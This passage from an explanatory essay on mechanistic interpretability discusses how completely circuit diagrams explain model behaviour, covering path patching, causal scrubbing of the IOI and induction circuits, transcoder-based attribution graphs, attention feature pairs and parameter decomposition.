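The next table shows the sum of all four paths' contributions, measured both by restoring each path while the others carry 0 and by removing each path while the others carry 1.

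| f₁(z) | Total effect | Sum when restoring each path alone | Sum when removing each path alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2z | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| max(0, z − 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| min(z, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In the non-linear cases, the separate contributions add up to 75% or 125% of the total, so a path doesn't have a fixed share. A list of paths still has a definite score, because the test runs the whole list at once. GPT-2 small is non-linear in its MLPs, attention weights and layer norms, so a researcher can't measure how close the IOI diagram comes to 100% by adding up the effects of its arrows.

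### Many small paths

GPT-2 small has roughly 10¹⁷ paths, and the average path passes through 17 heads or MLPs. Only 157 paths pass through at most one, 11,298 pass through exactly two, and about 504,000 pass through three. Even if short paths contribute most of the effect, about half a million paths have three components or fewer.

Suppose ten paths in a model each carry 5% of an effect, another thousand each carry 0.05%, and, for simplicity, these shares add up. A researcher who discards every path below 1% keeps the ten large ones and explains 50% of the effect. The other half is spread over the thousand small paths, each one-twentieth of the threshold.

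Lowering the cut might not help. On IOI, 0.05% of GPT-2 small's mean logit difference is about 0.002. If a path's effect typically varied by 0.1 from sentence to sentence, an average over 200 sentences would have a standard error of 0.007, about four times the effect. Sending the other input along all thousand paths at once would halve the logit difference, which is easy to detect. Proportion explained can therefore show that half of the effect is missing, but not which paths are responsible.

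### The textbook account of induction

Induction heads were a good test of whether a short list of paths is enough, because researchers already had a standard explanation of how they work with previous-token heads. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a previous-token head marks "athan" as following the first "N", so an induction head at the second "N" can find "athan" and copy it.

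Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. From the attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They then measured how well the model predicted each next token in 100,000 passages of web text. All paths that avoid the two induction heads kept the real input throughout. A score of 0% therefore means the account does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and a score of 100% means the loss is unchanged on every token.

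The textbook account allows three routes into an induction head, with the value and query coming directly from the token embeddings and the key coming from the previous-token head. Each route explained between 49% and 64% when tested alone, with the induction heads' other two inputs left intact. When all three were tested together, they explained only 28.2%.

| Account | Value | Query | Key | All together |
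|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With other first-layer heads at the relevant positions | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With a window of three recent tokens | | | | 55.2% |
| With direct copying of earlier tokens | | | | 73.5% |

The first refinement added routes through several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. When they do, they write a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could have learned to read along with the original. Adding these routes helped the value and query a lot but hardly changed the key, so tokens further back probably mattered. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then let the heads compare a few recent tokens instead of one, which raised the combined score to 55.2%. A match of two or three tokens is stronger evidence than a match of one that the earlier passage is about to repeat.

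To see what was still missing, the researchers looked at the tokens on which the loss changed. The altered model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the passage, even where induction wouldn't predict them. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it raises the chance of any earlier token that tends to repeat, whatever came before it. Before this refinement, the account explained about 76% of the effect on tokens chosen because induction helps, and about 46% on uncommon words that had appeared earlier. Adding the routes for parroting brought the overall score to 73.5%.

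This is mixed evidence about the fourth premise. Most of the missing effect lay in a few routes that people could find and describe, rather than in thousands of tiny ones. But this model has only 81 paths, if we count each head's query, key and value inputs as one and again ignore positions. The standard explanation of the best-known mechanism left out over 70% of the effect even in such a small model, so a short list for GPT-2 small needs a direct test too.

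### Where a few heads were enough

A second experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supports the premise much better. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that 20-", using numbers from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. To find the heads that use the first number, they replaced each head's activation, one head at a time, with its activation from a prompt with a different number, and ranked the heads by how much the model's predictions changed.

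The top two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, explained 72.8% when the remaining 142 received the other input, and the top eight explained 98.0%. The other 136 heads therefore had little effect even when altered together, unlike the thousand small paths in the invented example.

However, the account with two heads still allows 16,384 paths, because all the MLPs kept running and a path can use or skip each of the two heads and each of the 12 MLPs. The other prompt also always contained a number, so the test doesn't measure what makes the model predict a number at all. When every head received the other number, the model still put 88.1% of its probability on numbers, the same as normal. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead added random noise to the number's representation, this fell to 26.9%.

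The unlisted heads may contribute more than 2% even when the listed heads explain 98.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. If there are nine components and the diagram lists five, those five always decide the vote and explain 100%, although the other four also vote every time. They conclude that the measure tests whether a list is sufficient, not whether it is complete.

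The choice of measure can also inflate the score. If the model is usually right and confident, the other input makes its loss very large, and therefore the total effect too. Even a poor account then leaves only a small fraction of the total unexplained. For such cases, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with a model that guesses uniformly.

### Causal scrubbing

Proportion explained tests which routes matter but not what information they carry. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a stricter test that covers both. A researcher first draws a simple graph of what the model supposedly computes and matches each node to a part of the model. The researcher then replaces activations in every way that should not hurt the model's performance if the graph is right.

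For example, suppose the model receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. It can also change the third number freely, since the researcher considers it irrelevant. The method works back from the output, making such replacements at every step. If the researcher is right, the model should still perform as well on average.

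Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the researcher makes no claims about what each part computes. Causal scrubbing usually needs more inputs, because each part's activation may come from a different input. Redwood Research tested it on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers claimed that three heads supply the important information, then added claims about where those heads get it. A description of two of the heads recovered 88% of the model's performance, a description of the third recovered 84%, and the two descriptions combined recovered 72%. The combined description allowed more replacements, with activations from as many as 51 inputs in one run.

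The same researchers report a separate test of what appears to be Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' induction model in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. This time they measured average loss on tokens where induction is likely to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated passage. The textbook routes recovered 90% of that gap for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query, but only 35% when all three were tested together.

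Four refinements followed:

| Change to the account | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 35% |
| Use first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Let keys and queries use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Let four first-layer heads run without restriction | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The researchers preferred the account with 86% to the one with 91%, because it says more about what the heads do. Three of the four unrestricted heads usually attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy gives the same result as attending to the token itself, so the researchers could replace a complicated attention pattern with a simple one. The simplified heads leave a small remainder, and the test fills it in from another passage. (Diagrams built from features can instead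 keep an unexplained remainder in the graph, as an error node.)

The choice between 86% and 91% shows that a percentage means little unless the reader knows which account it belongs to, because a researcher can raise the score by leaving more of the model unrestricted. An account that leaves the whole model unrestricted always scores 100%.

### The IOI circuit under causal scrubbing

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, tested its circuit while working at Redwood Research. He gave the paths in the circuit the correct sentence and the other paths a sentence from the same template with random names.

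His first hypothesis allowed only the connections between heads shown in the published diagram. Each connection had to enter the same input (query, key or value) at the same token position as in the diagram. Any of these paths could also pass through MLPs, because explaining MLPs was outside the study's scope. The average logit difference fell to 1.85, 50% of the original.

The second hypothesis was stricter inside the circuit, keeping only direct connections between heads and removing the routes through MLPs. It allowed more paths at the edges. For example, every head and MLP could help form the queries of the S-inhibition and induction heads, and the name movers' keys and values could use the first MLP. Even so, the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%. This suggests that the connections drawn between heads depend heavily on the MLPs between them.

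The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test and 64 in the second. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the first score is so far below 100%. But the average is a poor guide to any particular sentence. If the logit differences followed a bell curve, the model would favour the wrong name on about one sentence in five under the first hypothesis and about one in three under the second. GPT-2 small normally does so on fewer than one in a hundred.

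Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model, but he didn't really know how to interpret the scores. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the large logit difference, but that many more paths matter and have no known short description. The results left him with a lower opinion of the explanation than the faithfulness score had, but he didn't strongly doubt the paper's claims.

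He gave two reasons why the scores fall so far below the 87% from ablating nodes. Resampling does more damage here than mean ablation, and his test selects paths, whereas the original left all connections between the circuit's heads intact.

The choice of replacement probably matters more than the second reason suggests. When Miller and colleagues removed the extra connections with mean ablation, the score rose to about 150% instead of falling. The two tests differ in other details, so the comparison isn't exact, but cutting the unlisted connections doesn't always weaken the circuit. In both tests, the listed paths alone don't match the model's preference for "Mary".

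### Errors that cancel in the average

Variengien's 50% comes from comparing two averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel, as they can in the 87% score. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues show that a wrong account can get a perfect score when errors cancel.

In one example, a model adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. It gets the right sum but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. If someone wrongly claimed that the model ignores the last number, causal scrubbing would test the claim by replacing that number with 1 or −1 at random. The error would fall to 0 in a quarter of cases, rise to 4 in another quarter, and stay at 2 in the rest. The average error would still be 2, so the claim would recover 100% of the loss even though it leaves out a path that affects every answer.

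Such cancellation is easier to miss when a model makes many errors, because swaps then have more room to improve its answers. Redwood Research also points out that leaving out something harmful, such as the negative name movers, can hide that something useful is missing.

Comparing the two models on each input before averaging would fix this. Half the time, replacing the last number in the example changes the output by 2, so the average change is 1, which the test would detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in their induction experiment by averaging the absolute change in loss on each token. In the discussion of the pitfalls, one commenter proposed comparing the models' full output distributions, which would also reveal changes that don't affect the loss.

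Averaging over prompts can be reasonable, however, because it can remove effects unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model decides which of two animals is bigger. The model may also favour the animal with the more common name, regardless of size. If half of the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, that preference helps as often as it hurts and cancels out in the average. Comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt would require the circuit to include the preference. Another commenter argued similarly that an explanation of a model's good performance shouldn't have to reproduce random interference inside the model.

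Another proposal is to still average the error, but to look for the most damaging swaps that the account permits. In the addition example, always replacing the last number with 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3. This is probably a better test of completeness, because the search can use anything important that the account omits to increase the error. The result would depend on how good the search was.

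For the IOI circuit, a measure that kept errors on different sentences from cancelling out would probably make the diagram look less complete. The average error on individual sentences must be at least as large as the error in the average, and is probably larger because results vary so much between sentences.

### Whether the test is too harsh

An early commenter on causal scrubbing worried that it is too strict a test of whether a circuit is real. Replacing activations independently at many points can create combinations that never otherwise occur, so the model may fail because of the mixture and not because the proposed circuit is wrong. Redwood Research explains that independent replacements can also make a circuit look better than it is by removing harmful correlations between activations.

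This objection seems weaker for the IOI test than for the parenthesis test. In Variengien's IOI test, the unlisted paths received sentences of the same kind with different names, while the circuit's paths kept the correct sentence. The replacements could still push the model towards the wrong answer, but the circuit did not have to process dozens of unrelated inputs at once.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the designers of causal scrubbing, replied that the method works out a strong prediction of the researcher's own account. If the account implies that certain swaps are harmless and they turn out to be harmful, something in it must be false. That is hard to dispute when the account is meant to be exactly right. But nobody had claimed that the IOI circuit was exactly right, and the reply doesn't show how far a score of 50% is from a useful explanation.

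A few months after Shlegeris and his colleagues published the method, he wrote that he regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an account that scored 95%, but he couldn't say whether a lower-scoring one was mostly right with minor omissions or basically wrong. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. The IOI circuit scored only 50%, but it does better by that standard, since Wang and colleagues used it to design sentences where a second "Mary" confuses the model.

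Shlegeris later concluded that the low scores were fair because the explanations were unimpressive, and that few researchers adopted the test partly because it made their explanations look bad. He also came to think that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are not feasible. These experiments can't support such a broad claim, because the IOI result concerns one diagram, and the induction explanations improved from 35% to 86% when researchers used the test to find what was missing.

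### Isolating one path at a time

The IOI search could have missed paths because the effect Wang and colleagues measured for each arrow combined all the routes from that arrow to the output. In *IPE* (isolating path effects), Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) describe a way to follow a change along a single path from the embedding to the logits.

Suppose a path runs from component a to component b and then to the output. If f is what a component computes and x is its normal input, the method calculates

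Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

The first line removes a's output. The second calculates how b's output would change if only b's input reflected the removal. The method then adds Δb to the final residual stream and measures the effect on the logits. All other components keep their normal outputs, so the change reaches the logits only through this path. For a longer path, the second line repeats at every step. When the method replaces a path's information instead of removing it, the first line uses a's output on another input minus its output on the original.

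In the two-layer example, removing f₀'s output from the path through f₀ and f₁ lowers the input of f₁ from 1.5 to 1. If f₁(z) = 0.2z, the output falls by 0.1, as in the table. If f₁(z) = max(0, z − 1), it falls by 0.5, which is everything f₁ writes. Removing the path that reaches f₁ directly also lowers the output by 0.5, so the two effects sum to 1, twice what f₁ writes. Isolating paths therefore makes each effect precise, but the effects can't be added to get a total.

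Brunello and colleagues can't test every path, so they search backwards from the logits. They start with the last component on a path, measure its effect and extend the path towards the embedding only if the effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a completed path never contributes more than its unfinished part. The assumption can fail if two ways of completing the path have large but opposite effects, which cancel out and make the unfinished part look unimportant. The search also misses any group of small paths below the threshold.

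On IOI in GPT-2 small, a search with a low threshold found 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-derived circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The high overlap in nodes is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found important heads, because the two searches used different methods. The low overlap in edges is harder to interpret. Brunello and colleagues attribute it to the much larger number of possible edges. Some arrows in the hand-derived diagram might also stand for many routes that have a large effect together, but whose individual effects are too small to pass the threshold.

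The removal and replacement versions of the search found somewhat different nodes, and together they recovered every node in the reference circuit. In the removal version, Brunello and colleagues kept only paths that raise the right answer's logit, and they left the negative name movers out of the reference. The comparison therefore can't show whether their search would find paths that lower that logit.

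As they lowered the threshold, the number of paths grew exponentially, and so did the number of paths they had to include for each new edge. They think the current method needs too much computation for much larger models, and suspect that it did badly on Qwen-2.5 because the search stopped with too few edges. This growth shows that GPT-2 small has many paths with small measurable effects on IOI, but their combined effect could still be small, because the individual effects could overlap or cancel. To measure the combined effect, a researcher would have to keep the large paths on the correct sentence and change all the small ones at once, as Variengien did with the paths outside the hand-derived diagram.

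## Features spread across heads and layers

A diagram can list every relevant attention head without showing what passes between them. In the IOI circuit, for example, one arrow represents both name and position signals. This counts against the fifth premise of the optimistic argument, which is that attention heads and layers are the right units for the diagram.

One component can carry many features because of superposition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. In an invented example, a component writes only two numbers but uses three features, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later component checks for a feature by multiplying each number by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adding the products,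 ignoring the sum if it is negative.

| Active features | Component writes | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. Neither number identifies a feature by itself, so a diagram that used the two numbers as nodes would be hard to label.

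A feature can be spread over several components. If three heads each write feature A at strength 0.33, a later component reads A at nearly full strength, but ablating any one head removes only a third of the signal.

### Dictionaries of features

Researchers look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a model's activations. Leaving aside constant terms, it computes

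a = σ(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec a

Here x is the activation, a is a much longer list of feature strengths, and σ sets most of that list to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and researchers label the feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

An SAE describes the stream before and after an MLP but not what the MLP does in between. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trace paths through transcoder features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They extend the paths one step at a time, keep those with the largest attributions and merge them into a graph. They add that error nodes can account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce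 and for the paths the search leaves out.

A dictionary can miss a large part of what it is trained to reproduce. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of transcoder on an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The best one left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, with 360 features active per token across 36 layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15–19. Ameisen and colleagues find that features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so the gaps may be largest where a diagram of features would be most informative.

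### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits", whose nodes are SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, then used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the model's answer and kept the features with large effects. They treated the part of each activation that the SAE missed as an error node, so the features and the error still added up to the original activation.

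On subject-verb agreement, these feature circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour with far fewer nodes than circuits made of neurons. Marks and colleagues tested completeness by removing the circuit from the model, and found that removing a few features did about as much damage as removing many more neurons.

The error nodes complicate the comparison because each is a whole vector and could carry many features at once. When Marks and colleagues left out the residual stream's error nodes, the circuits performed much worse. Leaving out only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A short list of labelled features can therefore depend on a few large, unlabelled nodes.

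### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced features on one prompt at a time. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

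Here ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, and a^{ℓ′} lists the feature strengths in layer ℓ′. If a model repeats the same step in several layers, one cross-layer feature can represent every repetition. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. The largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the research model on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence.

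The graph is built from a local replacement model, which applies to only one prompt. This model adds back the exact error of every reconstruction and freezes the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their original values. Its output therefore matches the original model's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would produce it even with a useless dictionary.

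Freezing these steps makes the direct connections between features linear. If a feature s has strength a_s and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to a feature t, the edge between them has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

and the input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an effect back to an error node can't trace it any further.

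Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They measure each node's influence on the output over all paths, keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total, and then prune the edges. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group those with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. Some graphs are incomplete even before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar procedure that computes connections only for the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

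In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph contains a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path from Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A diagram of heads and MLPs could show that some MLP matters for the answer, but not that it helps supply the name of a state.

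### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from tokens or features, with influential nodes counting for more. The completeness score differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

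If error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 90% for a chain of any length, but the replacement score is 73% (0.9³) for three steps and 48% (0.9⁷) for seven. Longer explanations therefore tend to get lower replacement scores.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone". With the cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37, probably because the paths were longer. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

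Pruning lowers the scores further, because the pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read leaves about a third of the weighted input unexplained. The supernode drawings in the case studies leave out more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because such drawings often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem".

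The scores also count some unexplained things as explained. A feature counts in full even if its label is wrong or too vague, and Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to account for when a feature is active. The frozen attention patterns don't count as errors either, so a graph could score 1.0 on both measures without showing why any head attends where it does.

### Whether the graph matches the original model

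A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

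These results support using the graphs to generate hypotheses, although some of the tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, a disturbance is almost certain to have the direct effects that the graph predicts, because both follow from the same fixed weights, so only the later steps of a chain really test the graph. To change the model's answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength instead of just switching them off. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms.

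Cross-layer features can also hide steps that the original model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model does amplify the signal from layer to layer, the graph leaves this out.

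Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is difficult to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One of the failures was a disguised request for malware, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

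### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where frozen attention made a graph "essentially useless". For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Earlier work on induction heads had already explained this step, so the graph covers less of the mechanism than that work did.

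An attribution graph of IOI with frozen attention would likewise show "Mary" being copied to the output, but it would omit the role of the 13 heads, half of the heads in the hand-derived diagram, that determine where the name movers attend. For this task, a diagram that shows only heads therefore explains more of the choice between the names than one that shows features but leaves out attention.

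The graphs also omit inactive features, and sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when a question is about a well-known person. A graph of active features doesn't show this suppression unless the researcher already suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand. Backup heads are hard to find for a similar reason.

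### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention patterns. Before a head converts its attention scores into weights, each score is a product of the stream at the query position and the stream at the key position:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If an SAE splits x_q and x_k into features plus an error, the attention score is the sum of one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part.

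Kamath and colleagues describe this for a longer sentence, in which the model has just read "Aunt Mary" for the second time and should continue with "Sue". The numbers below are invented, but the two large terms are pairs that they found:

| Query side | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" | Key: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
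| Error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The attention score is 7.0, and two matches account for most of it. The head attends to "Sue" because "Sue" followed "Mary" earlier and because "Sue" is an aunt's name. Errors enter on both sides, so a quarter of the score involves an unexplained part.

To add this information to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads carry each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with that distance. They therefore put SAE features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and its attention part is a sum with one term per head. But the connections through MLPs are no longer linear, and linearity was the main reason for using transcoders.

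The method recovered several steps that the earlier graphs lacked. In the "Sally" example, a set of heads attends from name features to features for the title before a name. Through these heads, the word "Sally" receives the information that "Aunt" came before it. Other heads then use the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name to find "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from the key side of those heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

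They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads reduced the number needed by more than half, so they suspect that other heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect. One step in a diagram of features can therefore involve many heads, which fits the idea that a function can be spread over several components.

On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option that had "correct answer" features on it. Moving these features to a different option changed the model's answer. But error nodes hid much of how the model identified the correct option.

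Using this method, Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found that one set of heads responded directly to a match between "banana" and "yellow", while another set responded to a mismatch such as "banana" and "red". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had guessed that Haiku would first recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

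An attention score still only partly explains where a head attends, because attention also depends on the scores at other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score for "Sally" is high or because all the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to identify the ones that suppress attention elsewhere. Many newer models also encode word position inside the query and key computation, so features of the stream don't capture it.

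Earlier researchers had split attention scores in a similar way for IOI, using the manual circuit analysis to choose the heads. There, the features made the arrows in the existing diagram more specific but did not replace the diagram.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Adding features to a dictionary can reduce the error, but the features may not all correspond to something in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for about half of all feature activity in the later layers. The other features varied more between training runs and poorly matched how the original MLP responds to small changes in its input.

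Researchers trained transcoders of different sizes and checked which features had a close match in a second run. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match. In a dictionary of a million, only about 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. Larger dictionaries usually leave less error, but a second researcher who trained one might get a graph with mostly different nodes.

Larger dictionaries can also make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. With larger transcoders, each feature tended to be active on even fewer of these prompts. Researchers can group such features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and makes it harder to tell whether one mechanism applies to different prompts.

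Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much computation is missing. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the output. This left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but the predictions stayed closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour.

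Learned features are still useful alongside neurons because they give researchers more specific labels, particularly in early layers. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Neurons also respond to several unrelated things when only moderately active. However, the labels for learned features may describe the dictionary more than the model.

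### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition avoids a separate dictionary by splitting the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σ_i U_i V_iᵀ

where part i reads from one direction, V_i, and writes to one direction, U_i. Besides adding up to the original weights, the parts should be as simple as possible, and each input should need only a few of them. Removing the others, in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. A second network learns which parts each input needs.

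The last requirement is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The training procedure searches for the most damaging combination of removals, which makes it harder for the decomposition to find parts that reproduce the right output by a different mechanism.

The procedure takes a lot of compute. The largest language model that researchers had fully decomposed by mid-2026 had four layers. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the compute needed by splitting only the parts of each matrix that the model uses on chosen texts and leaving the rest as one unexplained remainder. This let them study a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small.

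Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition produced 248 parts, some specific to one line and some shared. They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, and the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such a swap, so the result is good evidence that the parts play the roles they assigned to them.

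For a broader behaviour, the result is harder to read. To cover CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, the method needed 1,638 parts in the four-layer model. A version of the model with only these parts matched the original's predictions much more closely on CSS than on other text, but still differed noticeably on CSS. The researchers interpreted some parts by hand, such as one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. They do not explain how that part recognises CSS.

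The number of parts also depends on the chosen text. For the two Python lines in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 parts, while the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 on those lines. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two mechanisms are always active together on the chosen text, the method can treat them as one. A circuit may therefore be small only because the researcher chose text too narrow to separate the mechanisms.

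### A test for hidden redundant parts

Parameter decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms. Because it favours explanations with few parts, it tends to discard one of two mechanisms when either alone is enough. The targeted method then puts the discarded mechanism into the unexplained remainder.

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a simple test for this. They remove one part from the bare circuit, which contains only the parts the decomposition marks as active, and then remove the same part from the full model. If the removal damages the bare circuit much more, something outside the circuit probably does the same job as the removed part. The test is close to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion with one part removed at a time.

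The test is informative only if the removal clearly damages the bare circuit and hardly affects the full model. With invented numbers for the damage, the possible results are:

| Part | Damage to bare circuit | Damage to full model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.02 | A hidden part probably replaces X |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.45 | Nothing fully replaces Y, but partial help is possible |
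| Z | 0.03 | 0.02 | The test can't tell |

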